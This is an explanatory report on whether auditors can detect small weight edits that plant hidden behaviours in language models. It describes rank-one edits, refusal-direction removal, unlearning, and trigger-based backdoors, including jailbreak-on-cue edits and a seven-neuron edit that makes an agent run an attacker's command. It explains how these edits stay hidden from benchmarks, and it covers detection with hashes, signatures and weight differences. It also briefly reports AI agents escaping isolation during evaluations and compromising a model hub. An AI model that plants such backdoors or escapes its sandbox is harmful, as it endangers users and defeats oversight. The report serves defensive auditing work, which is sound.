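# Can auditors detect small weight edits that covertly change a model's behaviour?

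## What a small weight edit is and who could make one

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends almost entirely on a long list of numbers, its weights. During training, an optimiser adjusts billions of weights a little at a time until the model predicts text well and answers in the way its developer wants. The developer then saves the weights to a file, called a checkpoint, and the servers that answer users load that file. Anyone who can write to the file can change some of the weights directly. A weight edit is a direct change to a small, chosen part of the weights.

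Researchers developed weight edits for purposes such as correcting a wrong fact or removing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. The same operations can make a model misbehave, and an edited checkpoint has the same file size and runs at the same speed as the original. An auditor who has to vouch for a checkpoint needs to know whether someone has edited it and whether the available checks would reveal an edit.

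### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers. This vector passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds its output to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

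Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the feed-forward block then processes each token's vector separately. If $h$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of attention and $m$ the output of the feed-forward block, layer $l$ computes

$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

The parts of the model pass information to each other only through this shared sum. Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. A change to one matrix in an early layer can therefore alter the model's answer.

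Researchers describe layers as "reading" and "writing" directions. A direction is a vector of length one, and its dot product with the residual stream measures how much of that direction is present. Many researchers hypothesise that models represent concepts as directions, with one for sentiment, say, and another for truthfulness. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, including those in the residual stream.

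The feed-forward block is where many weight edits land. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, put its share of a typical transformer's weights at two-thirds and wrote its computation, leaving out constant terms, as a sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Neuron $i$ compares the input $x$ with its key $k_i$. The function $f$ turns negative results into zero, and the neuron adds its value vector $v_i$ to the output in proportion to what is left. Each neuron therefore responds to one direction in the input and adds one direction to the output. To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron, such as fragments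 about television shows or fragments ending in "substitutes". The values were harder to interpret. Even in the upper layers, the token ranked highest by a value vector matched the continuation of the neuron's top fragment only about 3.5% of the time. That is far above chance (0.0004%), but it makes the value vector a poor guide for an auditor trying to tell what a neuron does.

Most newer models use a gated version of this block, in which each neuron has two reading vectors, multiplies their results, and still writes along a single vector. In both versions, most neurons contribute little to any given token. Geva and colleagues found 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons active on a typical input. Some neurons, called dormant neurons, stay near zero on almost all ordinary inputs. They matter for security because someone can overwrite them without disturbing normal behaviour.

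### Adding one association: the rank-one edit

Suppose a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block receives a vector that stands for the Space Needle and returns one that leads the model to say "Seattle". To change the answer to "Paris", an editor can add to $W$ the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$:

$$W' = W + uv^\top, \qquad W'x = Wx + (v \cdot x)\,u.$$

The second equation shows that the edit adds $u$ to the output in proportion to how much of the direction $v$ the input contains. If the input is at right angles to $v$, the edit doesn't change the output. A matrix of the form $uv^\top$ has rank one, which is why this is called a rank-one edit.

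The best-known method of this kind is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It requires that the input $k$ for the chosen subject should now produce a chosen output $t$, and among all the matrices that satisfy this it picks the one that disturbs the other stored associations least, in the least-squares sense. The solution is a rank-one edit with

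$$v = C^{-1}k, \qquad u = \frac{t - Wk}{k^\top C^{-1}k},$$

where $C$ summarises the inputs that the matrix receives on ordinary text. Substituting $x = k$ gives $W'k = t$, as required. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. After the edit the model preferred the new answer in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the question. On similar subjects that should not have changed, it still preferred the right answer 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before.

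The legitimate use of a small weight edit is to correct a fact that has changed or that the model learned wrongly, without the expense of retraining. Meng and colleagues built ROME mainly to study where models store facts, and warned that others could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias.

The edit does not seem to erase the original fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for a single set of positions in the edited matrix that they could set to zero to undo many different ROME edits. In GPT-2 XL, zeroing one set covering 10% of the matrix restored the model's preference for the original fact in 82% of the edits they had not used to find the set. They suggest that the edit writes an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers follow at the expense of the original fact. This is encouraging for auditors because edits with unrelated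 content appear to share a mechanism.

### Removing a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion weights and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusal. Erasing this direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. A direction in the activations that corresponds to a behaviour in this way is called a steering direction.

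To make the erasure permanent, an editor can change the weights. If $r$ is the steering direction, with length one, and $I$ is the identity matrix, the edited matrix is

$$W' = (I - rr^\top)W, \qquad W'x = Wx - (r \cdot Wx)\,r.$$

The edited matrix computes its usual output minus the component along $r$. Multiplying out gives $W' = W - r(r^\top W)$, which is also a rank-one edit, with $u = -r$ and $v = W^\top r$. Editing one matrix is rarely enough, because every layer can write $r$ into the residual stream. The full edit therefore changes every matrix that writes there: the token embeddings and, in each layer, the output matrices of attention and of the feed-forward block.

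The edit hardly changes scores on ordinary benchmarks. Arditi and colleagues compared edited and original models on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, and nearly all the scores stayed within the 99% confidence interval of the original. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was the exception. Scores on it fell consistently, from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama-3 70B and from 55.4 to 51.9 for Yi 34B. An auditor without the original model's scores would mistake drops of that size for noise.

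The benign counterpart is an edit for models that refuse too much. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) describes a way to find a direction for false refusals, such as declining to explain how to cut the head off a fish, and separate it from the direction for justified ones. Removing only the false-refusal direction makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests and is intended to preserve its caution about harmful ones. An adjustable coefficient sets how strictly the method separates the two directions.

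The "refusal direction" may partly be a "harmfulness direction". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reference direction that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Another direction of the same kind had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with this reference (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). The similarity was only 0.39 for a direction that separates refused harmless prompts from answered harmless ones. An auditor who finds that someone has removed a refusal direction therefore still has to establish what the model lost.

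### Retraining a few layers to unlearn

The third kind of edit comes out of a short training run and has no formula for the new weights. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks, so that even a user who tricked the model into cooperating would get nothing of value. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning or RMU, uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain. In the form that Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) give in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, training minimises

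$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^f - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha_r\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert z^r - z^r_{\mathrm{orig}} \rVert^2.$$

Here $z^f$ and $z^r$ are the model's activations at one chosen layer on the two kinds of text, $u$ is a fixed random vector, $c$ sets its length, and $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ weight the two goals. The first term pushes the activations for all text on the forbidden topic towards the same meaningless point. As *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) explains, later layers then receive the same activations whatever the question was, so they cannot produce different answers. The second term keeps the activations for other text where they were in the original model.

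Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only the chosen layer and the two before it. They tested a first version of the method, then called CUT, which pushed activations along a computed "novice" direction instead of towards a random vector. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but accuracy on closely related harmless subjects, such as introductory virology, fell much more.

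The choice of $u$ matters to an auditor because it can change more than what the model forgets. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) aimed the forget-set activations along a concept's direction instead of a random one. The models still forgot the hazardous material, but they also became more truthful, more positive in sentiment or more likely to refuse, depending on the concept. The researchers call this both a possible hidden risk and a useful tool. A provider could therefore announce an unlearning run, show that the model had lost the forbidden knowledge, and change something else in the same step.

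### What "small" means

A matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a common size in models with around seven billion weights, has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-one edit can change every one of them, but 8,192 numbers describe the whole change (4,096 each for $u$ and $v$), or one for every 2,048 entries.

The table gives the same count for an illustrative model with a residual stream 4,096 wide, 32 layers and ordinary feed-forward blocks of 16,384 neurons. The row on neurons assumes the gated design, which has three vectors per neuron.

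| Edit | Numbers needed to describe it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one edit of one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | 16.8 million |
| Rank-one edit of one feed-forward output matrix | 20,480 | 67.1 million |
| Removal of one direction from every attention and feed-forward output matrix | 4,096 | 2.7 billion |
| Rewriting seven gated neurons | 86,016 | 86,016 |
| Retraining three layers | no short description | about 600 million |

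An edit can therefore be small in different ways. Removing a direction takes the fewest numbers to describe but changes the most weights. Rewriting seven neurons leaves more than 99.99% of the file bit-for-bit identical. RMU is small only compared with training the entire model. These counts don't measure how much the behaviour shifts or how large the weight changes are, since an editor can make $u$ long or short.

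### Edits that always act and edits that wait

Removing the refusal direction changes how the model handles every harmful request, so a tester who sends it a hundred of them will notice. A backdoor is harder to catch because its hidden behaviour, called the payload, appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in an AI agent by rewriting seven neurons. The trigger was a string of text, and the payload was a harmful command.

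Ordinary tests are unlikely to catch an edit that acts only on a rare trigger. If the trigger turns up by chance in a fraction $p$ of test inputs, then $n$ independent tests all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at one in a million and 10,000 tests, that probability is 99%. An attacker can make $p$ much lower still by picking an unusual trigger, and running the same kinds of test again adds almost nothing to the chance of finding it.

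The rank-one formula suggests that it is easy to make an edit conditional in this way, because the term $(v \cdot x)\,u$ stays small unless the input $x$ contains the direction $v$. For example, a legitimate ROME correction about the Space Needle has almost no effect until someone mentions the Space Needle. A covert edit could use the same formula to respond to a trigger.

Legitimate edits can also accidentally create something like a backdoor. Dang, Hoang and colleagues showed that an unlearned model may go wrong on a harmless question that contains a single token from the forget set. They describe unlearning as a backdoor attack in which the forget-set tokens are the triggers. Trigger-like behaviour in an unlearned model is therefore not by itself evidence of malice.

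### Who could make an edit

The most immediate threat is an employee of the developer with write access to the checkpoint, who can alter it after the safety evaluations and before release. Everyone downstream will assume that the evaluated and deployed models are the same. In the position paper *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) judge that developers' expertise makes them unlikely victims of malicious editing, except from insiders. They also rate the potential harm at the developer level as high, because so many others rely on the developer's model.

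An outsider can reach the same position by taking over an employee's account or the automated pipeline that converts, compresses and uploads checkpoints. Attackers can also target hosting sites. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, its own agents escaped their isolation and compromised parts of the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, the largest public hub for models. They do not say that anyone altered weights there, but the incident shows that storing weights on a well-known hub does not guarantee that they are unaltered.

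Suppliers of modified models could also make such an edit. Many organisations run a version of an open model that a third party has fine-tuned, merged with another model or compressed to fit cheaper hardware. Youssef and colleagues complain that hubs let anyone publish such a version with a claim of better performance and do not check that the claimed training produced the weights. A malicious supplier can deliver the promised improvement and an edit together, and the buyer can easily attribute any difference from the original to the improvement.

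The attacker doesn't need the resources of an AI laboratory in any of these cases. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a model with 70 billion weights costs less than five dollars in computing. Zeng and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only the weights and has no access to the user's prompts, the software around the agent or the machine it runs on.

Defenders have some protection against clumsy edits, because these can visibly damage the model. Holmov and colleagues report that ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5 on average and to more than one million in extreme cases, which anyone would notice. But Llama-3.2's perplexity barely changed, from 9.46 to 9.59, and Youssef and colleagues point to refined versions of ROME that avoid the collapses. Defenders would be unwise to count on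 an attacker being careless, especially an adaptive attacker, who knows the detection method and designs the edit around it.

### What the auditor has to work with

What an auditor can find depends heavily on access. A customer who uses the model through an online service can only send inputs and read outputs, which makes a backdoor with an unknown trigger nearly impossible to detect. Someone who has the checkpoint can look for unusual structure in the weight matrices without running the model. An auditor who is also allowed to run the model on suitable hardware can record activations, search systematically for triggers and test the effect of switching off individual neurons.

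An auditor's most valuable resource is a trusted copy, a checkpoint that the auditor has reason to believe is unaltered. Subtracting it from the suspect checkpoint, matrix by matrix, gives the weight difference, which contains every change to the weights. How much the auditor can trust the copy depends on cryptographic signatures and records of provenance. An in-house security team may well have a copy from before the suspected tampering. The buyer of a fine-tuned model may have only the public base model, in which case the weight difference includes both the advertised training and any other changes the supplier made.

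Auditors also differ in what they know beforehand. A test tuned to one editing method on one family of models is easier to build than a test for any edit, and published results mostly concern the easier case.

### Measuring a detection test

Researchers describe such tests with two rates. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of altered models that the test flags. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of unaltered models that it flags. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build detectors for the team's own seven-neuron style of edit, designed to work without a trusted copy of the model. The team reports a detection rate of 91.4% at a false alarm rate of 9.7%, which means missing about one altered model in twelve and wrongly flagging about one unaltered model in ten.

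Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, since a test that flags every model has a perfect detection rate. Most tests give each model a suspicion score, and the auditor flags models that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered model scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the test separates altered from unaltered models perfectly.

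A test can have a high AUROC and still be useless to an auditor who can tolerate few false alarms. Suppose that, of 100 unaltered models, five score above every altered model and 95 score below every altered model. The AUROC is 0.95, but an auditor who can tolerate a false alarm rate of only 1% has to set the threshold among those five, and the test then catches no altered models. For a company that screens thousands of checkpoints, the detection rate at a very low false alarm rate is more useful than the AUROC.

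Measuring a test's false alarm rate takes many unaltered models. A test that raises no false alarms on 20 unaltered checkpoints could still have a true false alarm rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

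## What hidden behaviours such edits have produced

Since 2023, researchers have used narrow edits to give models hidden behaviours. These edits have planted a false fact, fixed a model's answer whenever a certain word appears, switched off refusal on cue, and made an AI agent issue an attacker's command. Researchers have produced more ambitious behaviours over time while keeping the edits small. Attackers planted older backdoors by retraining the whole model, which could badly hurt its scores on unrelated tests. The best of the newer edits lower those scores so little that a tester would attribute the drop to chance.

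### False facts and fixed answers

In an early case, PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security used a rank-one edit to make GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, repeat one chosen falsehood. It then uploaded the model to Hugging Face and, as Zeng and colleagues recount, showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. The subject of the false statement acts as the trigger, so a tester who asks about anything else finds no sign of the edit.

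In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used editing to plant a backdoor triggered by a rare word. They edited three layers each in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, changing about 31 million of GPT-2 XL's 1.5 billion weights (2%) and 200 million of GPT-J's six billion (3%). When the trigger was present, the model called a film review negative, filed a news story under sport, or gave a person's mother tongue as Hungarian, depending on the task. In a fourth task, it replied with a negative opinion whatever the topic. Across the four tasks and both models, the planted response appeared for 96% to 100% of triggered inputs when the prompt contained no worked examples.

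The edit barely changed unrelated abilities. On a test of conversational question answering, GPT-2 XL's score fell from 44.5% to 44.3% and GPT-J's from 55.6% to 55.5%. Li and colleagues also planted the film-review backdoor in GPT-2 XL the conventional way, by training the whole model on poisoned examples. The backdoor worked just as well (99.3%), but the question-answering score fell to 31.6%, a drop that anyone who had the original model's score would have noticed.

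Fine-tuning did not reliably remove the backdoor either. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on the full clean set of film reviews, the trigger still worked every time in GPT-2 XL and 89% of the time in GPT-J. A buyer who fine-tunes a model for a new task therefore can't count on that to remove a backdoor.

A later method, MEGen (Qiu and colleagues, 2025), produces free-form text instead of a label. Another, Concept-ROT (Grimes and colleagues, 2025), uses a concept as the trigger instead of a word, so an auditor has no single string to look for. Zeng and colleagues note that as the payload gets longer, an attacker using this family of edits loses exact control of its wording. That hardly matters for an insult or a lie, but a computer command usually fails if one character is wrong.

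### Switching off refusal on cue

A trigger that stops a model from refusing is more useful to an attacker than one that makes it call film reviews negative, because the model will then help with any harmful request and the attacker need not decide in advance what to ask. JailbreakEdit (Chen, Zhang and Pei, 2025) attempted this by tying the trigger to an agreeable opening such as "Sure", which only helps if the model goes on to comply, and often it doesn't. *DualEdit* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that start with a yes and return to refusing a few words later, which it calls "safety fallback".

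Their own method still targets specific phrases, but it makes refusal phrases less likely as well as making agreeable ones more likely. It uses a single rank-one edit to one feed-forward matrix. With the trigger present, the edited Llama-3.1-8B answered 59% to 88% of the harmful prompts in each of three collections, compared with 46% to 75% for JailbreakEdit.

Without the trigger, the edited model answered 20%, 12% and 18% of the prompts in the three collections, compared with 34%, 9% and 25% for the unedited model. To a tester who didn't have the trigger, the backdoored model would therefore have looked safer than the original on two of the three collections.

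Average scores across seven other benchmarks rose by 0.5 points for Llama-2-7B but fell by 1.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. Jiang and colleagues call the degradation minimal, which is fair for the averages but not for every test. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 83.5% on a set of difficult school science questions, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.9% to 66.9% on a language-inference task. An auditor who had the original scores ought to ask about drops of that size.

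In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) wrote a steering direction that separates complying from refusing into feed-forward weights, rather than working through particular words as earlier edits did. The direction is much like the one Arditi and colleagues found, and it takes effect only when the trigger is present. The table gives results for their method, SteerEdit, on Llama-3-8B using StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests where an answer counts only if it contains usable harmful content. "Utility kept" is the average share of its original score that the model retained on three ordinary tests, covering open-ended answers, truthfulness and school mathematics.

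| Version of Llama-3-8B | Harmful requests answered, trigger present | Harmful requests answered, trigger absent | Agreed but gave nothing usable | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.0% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 100% |
| JailbreakEdit | 26.7% | 2.1% | 29.2% | 70.1% |
| DualEdit | 37.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% | 95.7% |
| Fine-tuned to contain a backdoor | 44.7% | 0.1% | 13.5% | 81.2% |
| SteerEdit | 53.5% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 98.6% |

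SteerEdit succeeded on 60% of the requests here in Llama-2-7B and 46% in Qwen2.5-7B, and an attacker who gets a refusal can reword the request and try again. The utility column shows that ordinary users would be more likely to notice the effects of JailbreakEdit. It cut the model's score for open-ended answers from 33.2 to 10.5 and raised its refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 23% in a test of over-caution. Users would complain about such a model but would not suspect a backdoor. SteerEdit lowered the open-ended score only to 32.1.

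Keeping such an edit hidden takes deliberate work. When Yin and colleagues left out the part of their method that preserves normal behaviour on ordinary inputs, the model answered 64% of harmful requests without the trigger and kept only 61% of its utility. They also tried removing the refusal direction outright, without tying the change to a trigger. That model answered more than 80% of harmful requests whether or not the trigger was present, and kept 56% of its utility. This loss of utility is hard to reconcile with the results of Arditi and colleagues, who found that the same kind of edit barely changed benchmark scores. Different tests can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both teams measured truthfulness and school mathematics. If those two scores had held steady for Yin and colleagues, even a zero on the third test, open-ended answers, would have left an average of 67%. The two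 implementations probably differed in a way that affected how much utility the model lost.

The success rates also depend heavily on who does the grading. Jiang and colleagues report that DualEdit worked on 66% of one collection of prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, but Yin and colleagues reran it with the stricter grading and report 35% on the same model and prompts. Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between two, though each team is still testing its own method against its rivals'.

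### Seven neurons and a command

In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published the Lazarus edit, which targets AI agents. In an agent, the model writes text, software runs any command in that text and returns the result, and the model continues from there. An attacker who can make the model write one particular command can therefore act with the agent's permissions. The command can be very short, since it only has to fetch a longer program from elsewhere.

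Zeng and colleagues put the payload in the last feed-forward block, where a neuron's output has the most direct effect on the next token. Each edited neuron promotes one token of the command. They rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that block of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model built for command-line work. This changed roughly 0.001% of the model's weights.

Ordinary behaviour survives because the chosen neurons were dormant to begin with. The researchers measured how much the model's next-token predictions on ordinary text shift when someone switches a set of neurons off. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. Even with 128 neurons switched off in Nemotron or in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, it stayed below 0.001. They also prove a bound. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of $\kappa$, and if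 a linear boundary cleanly separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, then some edit produces the whole payload while keeping the average difference between edited and original predictions below

$$\sqrt{\kappa/2} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes. "Difference" here means the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next tokens. For $\kappa = 0.001$ the first term is 0.022, or about two percentage points. The theorem covers only the texts that someone has checked, and a practical edit meets its conditions only approximately.

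The condition about separating inputs is realistic. Using the activations just before the last feed-forward block, a simple linear classifier distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with more than 96% accuracy in all three models the team studied. The unedited model's activations already encode the trigger by that point, so the edit only has to act on it. Some of the signal may come from the surrounding context, though. When the trigger was a string that appeared partway through a task, a classifier could do better than chance even before the string appeared.

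In the main tests, the payload was a harmless command that prints a marker, and the trigger was either a phrase in the user's request or a string that appeared later in the agent's work. The researchers fed the edited model recorded sessions and checked whether it predicted every token of the payload. With only 23 training examples, seven of which contained the trigger, the seven-neuron edit succeeded in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions for each kind of trigger. For the later string, training on 2,405 examples raised this to 99.7%. The larger set helped more with preserving ordinary behaviour, cutting the average KL divergence from 0.018 to 0.002.

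The payload never appeared in the trigger-free recordings, which numbered more than 2,000 for each kind of trigger. Zero occurrences in 2,169 recordings still allows a true rate of up to 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

Tests on recorded sessions somewhat overstate how reliably the edit works, because they supply the correct earlier tokens of the payload when the model predicts the next one. A model writing for itself has to get those earlier tokens right too. Zeng and colleagues therefore also let the edited Nemotron write freely for up to two responses per session. It produced the full payload in 98.9% of 1,074 sessions with the phrase in the request and in 98.7% of 1,009 sessions with the later string. In this setting the payload did leak, appearing in three (0.14%) of the 2,169 sessions that lacked the later string. Someone reading an agent's logs might notice such a stray command and discover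 the backdoor.

The edit was less reliable in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Editing six neurons worked in 51% of triggered recordings after training on 23 examples, and in 83.7% after training on 2,393. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives a range of 51% to 99.5% for the tuned edits on this model and Gemma-4-31B, depending on the set-up. Three models are too few to say whether size makes the edit harder. Even a 51% success rate doesn't offer much protection, because if triggered sessions are independent, an attacker has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in two sessions.

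Without the final tuning, the edit had much larger side effects. In one Nemotron setting, its KL divergence on ordinary text was 2.8, more than a thousand times the figure with tuning, and a change that large would probably be noticeable in everyday use. Tuning reduced the side effects in every setting but lowered the success rate in a few.

The payload also has to be in the format that the software around the model expects. This format differs between agents, and the right command in ordinary prose does nothing. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit on Qwen3.6-27B to work with several agents, this time with a command that deletes a decoy folder. The edited model produced the correct text in 75% of triggered sessions for one agent, 26% for another, and 40% for a third whose format was absent from the training examples. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the victim runs would therefore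 have a considerably lower chance of success than the headline figure.

### Four tasks out of 88

A company might test its models on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, before deploying them. Zeng and colleagues ran it on the original Qwen3.6-27B and on two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger. Each model attempted each of 88 tasks once, and none of the tasks contained a trigger. The original solved 41 tasks (46.6%), and each edited version solved 37 (42.0%).

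A loss of four tasks sounds like something a tester should investigate. But a score from 88 single attempts is imprecise. Treating each task as an independent trial, the standard error of the original's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.466 \times 0.534}{88}} \approx 0.053,$$

which is 5.3 percentage points, or 4.7 tasks. On the same assumption, two equally good models would differ by four or more tasks in over half of all such comparisons.

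That calculation overstates the noise, because both models were tested on the same tasks and some tasks are easy or impossible for both. A stricter comparison uses only the tasks where their results differed. The worst case for the edited model would be failing four tasks the original solved and solving none the original failed. If the models were equally good, all four differences would favour the same model with probability $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 12.5%, so even this result would not meet the usual 5% threshold for significance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a true drop of this size, the tester would need roughly 1,900 independent tasks for each model.

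That both edited versions scored 37 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both are compared with the same single run of the original. If that run was lucky, both edits look worse than they are. The team's mathematics results are also weak evidence that the edits lowered performance. On 30 competition problems from 2025, with eight answers to each, the original was right 61.7% of the time and the edited versions 57.5% and 60.4%. On 30 problems from 2026, the figures were 65.8%, 65.4% and 65.8%.

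No edited version beat the original on any of these averages, so the edits may well slightly reduce performance. But compressing or fine-tuning a model can reduce it as much, and an auditor couldn't infer from a small decline in mathematics that the model will run a stranger's command.

### How close this is to a real attack

The success rates above count how often the model writes the payload. Whether harm follows depends on the rest of the agent, whose software may ask a person for approval or run the command in an isolated environment with no network access. The Hacker News describes one demonstration of a complete attack, in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons worked normally for three turns on a broken web server. After a connection error, it issued a command that downloaded a remote script, and the script ran with full administrator rights inside the test container. Zeng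 and colleagues have no success rate for complete attacks, which they list as a limitation.

Payload length is also limited, because each additional token takes roughly one more neuron. But a short payload can be enough, since a command that fetches a program may be only a handful of tokens long. Restricting what the agent can reach helps defenders more than the length limit does.

All the experiments in this section used open-weight models, the largest with 31 billion weights. The method does not depend on a model being public, but whether the edit works as well on the largest commercial models is unknown.

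*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has seen no attacker use the technique. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company did not make the method public until November 2026.

Lack of skill is unlikely to hold attackers back for long. Zeng and colleagues say that Claude Code, an AI coding agent, came up with their core idea in February 2026. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a cheap language model could plant backdoors in small models by editing their weights on its own, at an average cost of $1.74 a run.

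## Comparing a model with a trusted copy

An auditor who has a trusted copy should first check whether the suspect checkpoint is identical to it. If every bit matches, the suspect contains no edit that the trusted copy lacks. If some bits differ, the auditor has to tell a covert edit from the changes the developer intended.

### What a hash proves

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one. An auditor therefore needs only a reliable record of the trusted copy's hash to tell whether a checkpoint has changed.

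The size of an edit doesn't affect whether a hash check detects it. The check would find the seven-neuron edit by Zeng and colleagues as surely as it would find a complete replacement of the model.

Harmless changes alter the hash too. A developer who saves the same weights in another file format, or splits them across more files, gets new hashes for an unchanged model. Converting both copies to the same format and hashing each matrix separately avoids this problem and shows the auditor which matrices to examine.

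### What a signature adds

If a download page provides both a checkpoint and its hash, an intruder who can replace one can probably replace the other. A digital signature protects against this. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for models. The publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. Besides the weights, the manifest can cover the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. This is useful because someone can change a model's behaviour through the configuration or tokenizer without editing the weights.

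The standard accepts several kinds of key, which don't all prove the same thing. A self-signed certificate shows only that the holder of some key signed the model, so the recipient has to find out elsewhere whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, ties the signature to a login identity instead. To check a model with the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the recipient names the identity they expect, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check.

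Other records describe where a version came from. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), treats the base model and the fine-tuning data as ingredients of a fine-tuned model, and recommends that each intermediate checkpoint list the one before it. An auditor can use such a record to decide which copy to subtract. One example in the guidance uses SHA-1, an older hash function, but in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Publishers should use SHA-256, as the guidance does elsewhere.

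An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a broader inventory of what went into a system. The security organisation OWASP runs a project to standardise these inventories, including a model's lineage. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that a G7 working group of cybersecurity agencies adopted minimum contents for them in May 2026. According to SecurityWeek, these contents are not mandatory and include a hash value and the algorithm that produced it.

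None of these records proves that the signed version was safe. If an insider edits a checkpoint before the release team signs it, every later check will confirm that customers received the edited model intact. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed manifests but note that provenance shows only who signed a model and whether it has changed since.

Signatures also rely on cryptography that may turn out to be weak. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on existing models. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, and those standards include signature schemes. Publishers of models that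 will stay in use for years have good reason to sign them again under those standards. An auditor who keeps the trusted copy offline can compare the files byte by byte without relying on cryptography.

### Subtracting one version from another

A hash check is of little use after a legitimate update, because the update changes the hash whether or not someone slipped in an edit. The auditor then has to look at the changes themselves. After confirming that both copies have the same architecture and converting them to the same number format, the auditor calculates the weight difference for each matrix:

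$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{trusted}}.$$

Some discrepancies show up immediately. If a supplier claims to have fine-tuned the whole model but only one layer differs, the claim is false. If the supplier names the wrong base model, the differences will be about as large as the weights themselves.

For each matrix that differs, the simplest measure of the change is its total norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Dividing this by the norm of the trusted matrix makes layers of different sizes comparable. The auditor can also calculate the norm of the change to each neuron's reading and writing vectors and look for neurons that changed far more than their neighbours.

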